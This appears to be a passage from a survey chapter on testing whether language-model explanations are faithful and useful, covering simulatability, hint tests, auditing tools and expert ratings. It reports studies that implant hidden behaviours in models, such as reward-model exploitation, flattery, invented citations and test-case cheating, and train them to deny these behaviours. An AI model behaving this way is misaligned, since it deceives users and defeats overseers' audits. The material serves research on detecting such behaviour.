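The sum is over the possible answers, and the average is over the changed versions. In the nurse example, the effect of swapping genders is 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42. None of the explanations cited gender.

The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between their effects and how often the explanations cite them. For the triage note, the figures might be:

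| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sepsis screen | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The correlation is −0.29, mainly because the explanations rarely mention the most influential concept. The table also shows what the explanations leave out, which a single score for the whole explanation would not. Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, they found that the models' explanations hid the influence of safety measures as well as of bias. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

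The score doesn't check the direction of an effect. An explanation that counts a candidate's age in her favour gets the same credit if her age counted against her. Changing one concept at a time also misses redundant information, as it did when two sentences reported the same fever. The rewritten questions may also not make sense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the method produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records.

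### Do correct answers have less faithful explanations?

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used a simpler version of this test on six models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if the answer changed, and scored the explanation by the share of the listed concepts that were causal.

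On average, only 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts were causal. Explanations of correct answers scored 0.212, compared with 0.398 for wrong answers. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models may reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

Their own data support a simpler explanation, which is that some answers are easier to change than others. They also paraphrased each question three times without meaning to change its content, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. Subtracting that figure from 1 gives the share of paraphrases that changed the answer:

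| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MiniMax | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MedGemma | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.28 | 0.51 |

For three of the six models, a supposedly harmless paraphrase changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept did. A paraphrase alters more words than a deletion, so the comparison isn't exact, but a changed answer is still poor evidence that the deleted concept mattered.

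This could account for the paradox. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.95, and deleting a symptom lowers it to 0.75. The answer stays the same, so the symptom counts as unused. If an unsure model gives a wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.41 and another 0.40, a tiny disturbance can change the answer, and whatever the researchers deleted counts as causal. The scores fit this pattern. They were lower for questions a model answered more consistently over ten runs (rank correlation −0.466), and lower on easy questions than on hard ones. MiniMax scored 0.035 on the easiest group and 0.382 on the hardest.

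Some of the deletions are also hard to interpret. In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the model cites DiGeorge syndrome as one of its concepts. The syndrome is the model's diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. They still counted the concept as causal because the answer changed.

This study doesn't show that correct answers have less faithful explanations than wrong ones, though a correct answer can have an unfaithful explanation. A fairer test would measure changes in probability, subtract the effect of a paraphrase, and compare correct and wrong answers given with similar confidence.

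### Predicting the model's next answer

The tests so far look for omissions or unnecessary text. Simulatability tests measure what a reader can learn from an explanation. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts its answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

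If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10. The most it could have risen is 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives a similar normalised gain, 0.30, from a much smaller improvement. When initial accuracy is that high, the denominator is small and a few lucky predictions can change the result considerably, so a study should report both the raw and the normalised gain.

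*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduced the normalised measure and used it on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model might read a patient's description and predict whether he has heart disease. The related question described another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. Choosing a second patient from the dataset avoids the inconsistencies that rewriting the first patient's description can produce. The study used 7,000 such pairs of questions, with five other language models as observers.

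Self-explanations helped observers to predict the answers of all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. The average normalised gain was 42.8 per cent on diabetes records but 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations didn't help or made predictions worse. Gains fell short of 100 per cent partly because a model's answers vary randomly between runs. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with the measured 35.6 per cent.

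Between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading: they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model and 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

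Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one that contains no special knowledge of the model. The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These are the normalised gains for the top three models in each family:

| Family | Own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
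| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) In every family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict it more than other models' explanations did, but the other models' explanations gave 88 to 95 per cent of the same gain. Observers mostly learned how a capable language model would plausibly reason about such a case, and little that was specific to the model they were predicting.

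### How the good and bad results fit together

A model can do well on simulatability tests and badly on hint tests because the two use different cases. Hint tests select cases where a planted cue changed the model's answer and measure whether the explanation mentions the cue. Simulatability tests measure how well explanations help people predict the model's answers, averaged over ordinary variations such as a patient's age or cholesterol. An explanation that cites vital signs may help a nurse predict a triage model's answers to most other notes without revealing that the model follows the consultant's opinion.

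Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained and tested models in both settings. They rewarded a model when its reasoning allowed a second language model, the simulator, to predict its answer to a changed question. In the hint setting, the changed question was the same one without the hint. They scored the results with the formula

score = √(recall × specificity)

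Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not hint-driven. If a model attributed every answer to the hint, its recall would be 1 and its specificity 0, so its score would be 0.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On a fifth, the trained model beat the best prompting method by 35 points. On one of these datasets, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The trained model still followed hints, but its output now disclosed this. For example, when asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, the model reasoned that it was wrong, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's view.

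The gains were much smaller elsewhere. When the questions were changed in more general ways, such as replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better explanations. Hints that argued against an option were also difficult. Qwen3-235B's score on these rose only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 on hints that argued for an option.

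The 35 points and the 2 points are on different scales, so their ratio means little. Hase and Potts also found that training on hints didn't improve explanations for the general questions, or vice versa. A developer who trains a model to pass hint tests therefore can't assume that its explanations have improved in general.

A hospital concerned about a particular influence, such as a consultant's opinion, should add it to its own notes and check whether the explanations mention it. If nurses will use the explanations to judge when the model is likely to change its rating, the hospital should measure simulatability on pairs of real notes. It should also examine each case where an explanation is misleading, because a good average can hide these cases.

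## Testing whether an explanation tool helps an investigator

An explanation can score well on the tests described so far and still be useless to someone trying to find out what is wrong with a model. To measure usefulness directly, researchers choose a fact that they know and an investigator doesn't. They give one investigator an explanation tool, withhold it from another, and compare how often each finds the fact:

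uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Suppose engineers train the triage model to write "urgent" whenever a note mentions Bay 4, then ask auditors what is odd about it. If 12 of 20 auditors find the rule with the tool, and 9 of another 20 find it without the tool by typing in notes, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Testing only the first group would make all 12 successes seem to be due to the tool.

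### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The model had learned to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer them that way.

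The result shows that people could find this objective. But four teams are too few to establish which tools helped, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Later studies therefore use investigator agents, which are language models that question the target model, call tools and write a report. Researchers can run an agent hundreds of times, and it starts each run with no memory of earlier ones.

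### Tools that put activations into words

Two of the tools in these studies translate activations into ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations and a question as input, and to answer in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried it on models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. It guesses wrongly quite often, and it rarely signals doubt because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

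*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. In that case, an investigator might as well read the text. The secret words avoid this problem because they don't appear in the prompt.

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so it does not directly require the description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports many false details in the descriptions. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Broad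 themes were more often right, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

They also gave the tool to agents investigating the model from Marks and colleagues' game. These agents could find the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When agents could search the documents that introduced the objective, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The scoring may have favoured the descriptions somewhat, because the researchers thought the LLM judge's earlier instructions undervalued evidence from the model's internals and added a clause giving credit for it.

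### Fifty-six models with a hidden behaviour

AuditBench extends the game to 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations and with documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to their behaviours, using a weaker and a stronger method. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

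The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model it was investigating in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration and ended each run with ten guesses. A language model then checked whether any guess described the implanted behaviour. A list of ten common faults would sometimes include the right one by luck, but the investigator with chat alone had the same advantage.

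| Tool added to chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Records of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

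The three best tools all work through prompting, with a helper that writes many varied prompts and returns the model's responses. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than chatting with the model. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the investigator had the model generate users' messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

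Five of the tools used the model's internals: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into vocabulary tokens. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against admitting it | Average change with internal tools (points) |
|---|---|---|
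| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

On models in the last row, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse. Much of text completion's lead comes from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. This is probably because it prompts a model to continue raw text, which resembles the documents the model learned from. If a triage model had picked up a bias from thousands of ordinary notes, its training data might contain no document describing the bias for it to reproduce.

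Each success rate in the first table comes from 896 runs covering only 14 behaviours. More runs on these behaviours would make the averages more precise but would give little evidence about whether the ranking holds for other behaviours.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some tools produced informative output without improving the investigator agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap arose partly because the agent didn't always use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never called the tool.

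Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time following up these confessions. With Petri's records, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

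The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

A poor result in such a study therefore doesn't prove that the tool's output lacks the answer, since a better investigator might have found it there. But for someone deciding whether to buy or build the tool, how much it helps a realistic investigator matters more than what its output contains.

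### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had implanted. Their system, CHIVE, takes prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations and collects 30 responses to each. A language model picks out unexpected behaviours, and an agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. After each edit, the system collects 30 new responses and counts how many show the behaviour.

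In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the product rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, as though "max" were an upper limit, and was wrong in 26 of 30 responses (87 per cent). When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 (3 per cent). Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the mistake, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

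The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change the rate of this behaviour by at least 30 points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded claims in between. The gap allows for random variation. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard deviation of about 13 points even when the edit has no effect, so chance could easily produce a change of 15 points but hardly ever one of 50.

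A second language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. This is a simulatability test, with the tool's output as the explanation. The predictor worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one tool. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
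|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also found no improvement with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or when they changed the number of tool calls and tried to improve the predictor's instructions.

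The tools' output did affect the predictor's answers. With descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they seldom described one as causing the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, only three came with a description that did. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user hadn't mentioned xqc, and the name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that the default setting didn't matter. In fact, changing the setting eliminated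 the behaviour, and the predictor had been closer to the truth when it had only the transcript.

### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both became substantially better at this on new conversations, including simulated safety tests from a different source. Their AUROCs were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when Opus read the same transcripts.

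The training also carried over to hint tests, although it wasn't designed for them. In one test, the user gave an opinion on whether someone had behaved badly, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards, it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The larger model still said yes in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered, so anyone relying on its answers would miss most of these cases. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier training on hints had carried over only narrowly, for example from one hint format to another, so the variety of CHIVE's examples may matter.

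These gains don't show that a model can inspect its own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about one of the two models, both learned to predict that model equally well. Training models to write full explanations instead of yes-or-no answers helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident claims that were often wrong.

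### How far the two studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with the clear benefit of similar tools on implanted behaviours. This overstates the difference for AuditBench, where sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model and internal tools as a group helped only on the easiest type. The tools had more striking success with the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game and with the secret words.

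Those successes may be partly due to the implanting. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces in its activations even when the prompt has nothing to do with the behaviour. An investigator can then look for any concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. If descriptions of the triage model's activations kept mentioning Bay 4 while the model read notes from other bays, the rule would be easy to guess. In the randomNum example, the cause is two words visible in the prompt, so no concept would seem out of place, and the difficulty is knowing that those words mattered.

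The investigator's task also differs between the studies. In AuditBench, the investigator has to come up with a hypothesis about the whole model, while in CHIVE the investigator is given a hypothesis and has to judge whether it is true. A tool could be good at suggesting causes and bad at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools are useful even for suggesting causes. They took four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had revealed a cause, and asked older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The right answer was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included.

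CHIVE also bars the predictor from editing prompts or activations, because that would mean running the experiment it is supposed to predict. This makes CHIVE a fair test of reading activations, but it excludes steering and patching, and a real investigator wouldn't normally face the restriction. Someone who wants to know whether the parameter names misled Gemma can rename them and rerun the model. The tools would be more valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when researchers suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. CHIVE can't test such cases directly, but it gives some reason to distrust the tools in them.

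When an explanation tool doesn't help, it remains unclear whether the tool is at fault or the activations lack the needed information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions contained information that the model had but couldn't readily report. But when the task was to tell whether a hint had caused a wrong answer, neither longer training nor a better design improved the results beyond the early stages. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, better descriptions won't help, and investigators will need interventions or circuit analysis.

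### What makes a valid test model

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that an implanted behaviour isn't enough to make a model a good test case. They compare each test model with the original it was made from, and set three criteria:

- The behaviour appears when it should, and not when the researchers remove its trigger.
- The model keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
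- Its written reasoning and its activations look natural, with no obvious sign of the special training.

They list AuditBench as having measured only the first, although Sheshadri and colleagues also mention checks for unintended behaviours and for damage to instruction-following.

Failing the second criterion can distort a comparison between tools. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer with a single word, and one gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Any internal tool would look good by comparison, because the simplest alternative, asking the model, no longer worked. Retraining the models by a different method restored most of their ability to converse and made their reasoning look more natural.

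Damage doesn't always make a model easier to read. Across the 19 models in a second published set, the logit lens revealed more about the implanted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues then built medical models with biases about patients' gender, age or race, and audited 163 of them. A related tool revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that conversed better.

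These are correlations, and the training method could affect both a model's quality and how easy its bias is to find. Since the relationship can run in either direction, researchers can't correct an uplift figure afterwards by assuming that a damaged test model made the tool look more useful than it is. They need to measure the damage and repeat the comparison on models trained in different ways.

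## Comparing explanations with the judgement of experts

If an explanation of a triage model's output lists fever, low blood pressure and a recent infection, a doctor can judge whether these are good reasons to suspect sepsis without access to the model. Her judgement measures the explanation's plausibility, but it can serve as a reference standard only if other doctors would give roughly the same answer.

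### What to ask an expert

| Request | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the passages that support the answer | A reference for heat maps | It covers only the marked texts, and experts differ in how much they mark |
| Write the reasons for the answer | A reference for self-explanations | Someone has to decide whether two texts give the same reason, and a good reason that the expert left out counts as wrong |
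| Agree on general criteria for the task | A way to score new explanations without asking the experts again | Criteria can miss unusual cases, and someone has to apply them |
| Rate finished explanations | A direct measure of how good they seem | Every new explanation needs new ratings, and raters may reward fluent writing |

Marked passages and written reasons became common through datasets built largely to train models. For e-SNLI (2018), Camburu and colleagues showed crowd workers about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The workers highlighted the words that justified the label and wrote an explanation. DeYoung and colleagues later included e-SNLI as one of the seven datasets in their ERASER benchmark.

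Almost anyone can explain why "a man is asleep" contradicts "a man is running", but few people can explain a triage rating. The e-SNLI workers also knew the label before they looked for reasons. A doctor who is told the diagnosis is sepsis will look for signs of sepsis, and may mark findings she would have passed over if she had read the note without knowing the diagnosis.

### How far two sets of marks overlap

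Suppose a doctor marks "Confused", "38.9", "118", "92/54" and "24" in the triage note, and an attribution method ranks "92/54", "Sepsis", "screen" and "sent" highest. They share one word. The method's precision is 1/4, because one of its four words is also the doctor's, and its recall is 1/5, because it found one of her five. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words marked by the method + words marked by the doctor) = 2 / 9 = 0.22

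A second doctor marks only "38.9" and "92/54", and the method's F1 against this doctor is higher, at 2/6, or 0.33. Both doctors mark these two words, so their F1 against each other is 4/7, or 0.57. A study should report this figure alongside the method's scores, since it makes little sense to expect a method to agree with each doctor more than they agree with each other.

### When 91 per cent agreement means little

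Now suppose two doctors read 100 explanations and decide whether each is medically correct:

| | Doctor B: correct | Doctor B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: correct | 90 | 5 |
| Doctor A: incorrect | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 91 explanations. But Doctor A accepts 95 per cent of them and Doctor B 94 per cent, so they would agree on most of them even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

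κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896, so κ = (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.13. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the doctors had both accepted 46 explanations, both rejected 45 and disagreed on the same nine, chance agreement would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.82.

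The low κ doesn't prove that the doctors were careless, because the sample contained so few bad explanations that they had little opportunity to show they could recognise one. Ten explanations drew an objection from at least one doctor, and the doctors agreed on only one of those ten. That count is worth reporting alongside κ because it shows where the doctors disagreed.

### Two clinicians and 120 explanations

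For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). One version measures how closely single raters agree on the actual score:

ICC = variance between explanations / (variance between explanations + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, used it to evaluate a language model that predicts whether patients in intensive care will die in hospital. Their model, also called TRIAGE, sets out the evidence for survival and the evidence for death before it gives a risk. Two clinicians rated four explanations for each of 30 patients on a scale from 1 to 5:

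| Source of the explanation | Consistency | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAGE, evidence for both outcomes | 4.55 | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| TRIAGE, evidence for one outcome | 4.43 | 4.32 | 3.93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.72 | 4.60 | 4.73 |
| Integrated gradients for another predictor, as text | 3.28 | 3.43 | 2.48 |

The ICC was 0.61 for helpfulness, 0.35 for consistency and only 0.11 for correctness. The low figure for correctness is probably partly due to a ceiling effect, where so many items get the top mark that the scale can't separate them. One clinician gave the maximum to 87.5 per cent of the explanations. Gwet's AC2, an agreement statistic less sensitive to lopsided ratings, was 0.59.

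An invented example shows how a ceiling lowers the ICC. Suppose the raters' differences and inconsistencies contribute a variance of 0.40 on both questions. If the explanations have a variance of 0.63 in helpfulness, the ICC is 0.63 / 1.03 = 0.61. If they have a variance of 0.05 in correctness, it is 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11. The raters are equally reliable in both cases, and the ICC for correctness is lower because the explanations differ less in correctness.

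The ceiling also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Explanations that covered both outcomes scored 0.03 points higher for correctness than those that covered one, but the ceiling left little room for a larger difference. The gap in helpfulness was 0.62 points. It was 0.93 in one clinician's ratings and 0.30 in the other's, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1's lead over TRIAGE came entirely from one clinician's ratings.

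The ICC also gives an idea of how many raters a study needs. If k raters score every explanation, the reliability of their average is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Jang and colleagues would need three clinicians for helpfulness and 33 for correctness to reach 0.8, a common target. Having 33 clinicians read the same explanations is impractical. It would be better to include some explanations with planted medical errors, or to ask the clinicians to list specific mistakes instead of giving an overall score.

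Adding raters doesn't make up for testing too few explanations. If raters approve all of 30 explanations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true approval rate runs from about 89 to 100 per cent. If they approve all of five, it runs from about 57 to 100 per cent.

### Blinding raters and handling disagreement

Raters shouldn't know which method or model produced an explanation, or which one the researchers hope will do best. Removing names is not always enough. Jang and colleagues shortened the integrated-gradients text to match their own model's explanations, so that differences in length wouldn't affect the ratings. But headings for both survival and death make an explanation easy to recognise, and a clinician may guess that it came from the new method. Researchers can give all the explanations the same layout, unless they are testing the layout itself.

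A doctor who reads a model's reasons before forming her own may adopt them, which psychologists call anchoring. To avoid this, she should record her own priority and reasons before she sees the model's. If the study is about explanations rather than answers, she should also rate them without knowing the patient's final diagnosis, since an explanation looks better once she knows the answer was correct. Researchers can detect fatigue and measure how consistent each rater is by showing each one the explanations in a different random order, with a few repeated.

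Disagreements have different causes and call for different treatment:

- If a rater misread the note, she can correct the rating.
- If two raters understood "helpful" differently, the researchers should rewrite the instructions and collect the ratings again.
- If two doctors read the note carefully and still disagree about how much weight new confusion deserves in a 71-year-old, the study should keep both views and score the explanations against each.

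A majority vote would erase that last kind of disagreement. Raters can discuss their differences afterwards, but agreement statistics should use the ratings from before the discussion, since any consensus they reach would inflate the agreement.

### T-FIX: criteria that experts approve once

Asking doctors about every new explanation is expensive. For *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts to approve a list of criteria for each of seven tasks. A language model can then apply these criteria to any number of explanations. The score measures what they call expert alignment, or how far an explanation's claims reflect what experts consider relevant.

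The experts were five doctors and surgeons, three cosmologists and two psychologists. OpenAI's o3 searched the literature and drafted the criteria. The experts then removed wrong or irrelevant ones, added missing ones, and revised the list until they were satisfied. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely after an infection.

An evaluator, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation in four stages:

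1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the answer. About 77 per cent of claims pass.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and judges whether each group matches the criterion completely (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0).
4. It gives each claim the best score of any group that contains it, and averages over all the claims, counting rejected ones as 0.

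The experts suggested the grouping because some criteria require several facts. SIRS, a set of warning signs for sepsis, requires at least two abnormal signs from a list. Suppose an explanation of the triage rating makes four claims: the patient is 71, which is above the age at which the risk rises, she has a fever, her heart rate is high, and she looks distressed. The age claim scores 1. The fever and heart rate together meet the SIRS criterion, so each scores 1. Distress isn't mentioned in the note, so that claim scores 0. The total is 3/4 = 0.75. Without the heart rate claim, the fever would be only a partial match, and the total would be (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

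The average covers only the claims an explanation makes, so omissions don't lower the score. An explanation that cited only the patient's age would score 1. Anyone who uses T-FIX to compare models should therefore also report how many of the relevant criteria each explanation covers.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models on 100 examples per task. These are the ranges across the models when the prompt simply asked for an answer and an explanation:

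| Task | Expert alignment | Performance on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter | 0.74–0.90 | Squared error 0.035–0.097 |
| Classify an astronomical object from its changing brightness | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% correct |
| Rate the politeness of a message from 1 to 5 | 0.83–0.89 | Squared error 0.68–1.05 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% correct |
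| Mark safe and unsafe areas in an image of gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 | Overlap 0.01–0.29 |
| Predict cardiac arrest from a heart trace | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% correct |
| Predict sepsis from hospital records | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% correct |

The quality of a model's explanations often didn't match the accuracy of its answers. GPT-5-mini had the highest alignment on the astronomical objects, at 0.89, but classified only 19 per cent of them correctly. On sepsis, the most accurate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the lowest alignment and the least accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the highest, although the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question themselves, didn't consistently improve alignment.

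Within each task, most correlations between alignment and accuracy were weak or statistically insignificant. Havaldar and colleagues describe the two as "orthogonal", a stronger claim than the data support. Their test could have missed a weak relationship, because with 100 examples it would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about 86 per cent of the time, but one of 0.2 only 52 per cent of the time and one of 0.1 only 17 per cent.

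The lower scores in medicine are also hard to interpret, because some of the gap may come from stricter criteria rather than worse explanations. A "thank you" may be enough to meet a politeness criterion, whereas SIRS requires two abnormal signs and the age criterion has a threshold.

### Ninety per cent of the draft unchanged

The experts left about 90 per cent of o3's criteria unchanged, which could mean that the draft was good or that they anchored on it. Reviewers can spot a wrong statement in a list more easily than an omission, especially when every entry has citations. Some errors also seem to have got through, because the heart specialists who later reviewed the scores objected to inaccurate definitions, including one that treated 30 as "advanced age".

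The draft criteria also came from a language model, the kind of system they are meant to judge. If language models tend to overlook a sign that experienced nurses rely on, o3 may have left it out of the criteria, and explanations that omit it would not be scored lower. Researchers could check for this by having one group of experts write criteria before seeing any draft, having another group edit the draft, and comparing the lists. They could also plant a few false criteria in the draft and count how many the experts remove.

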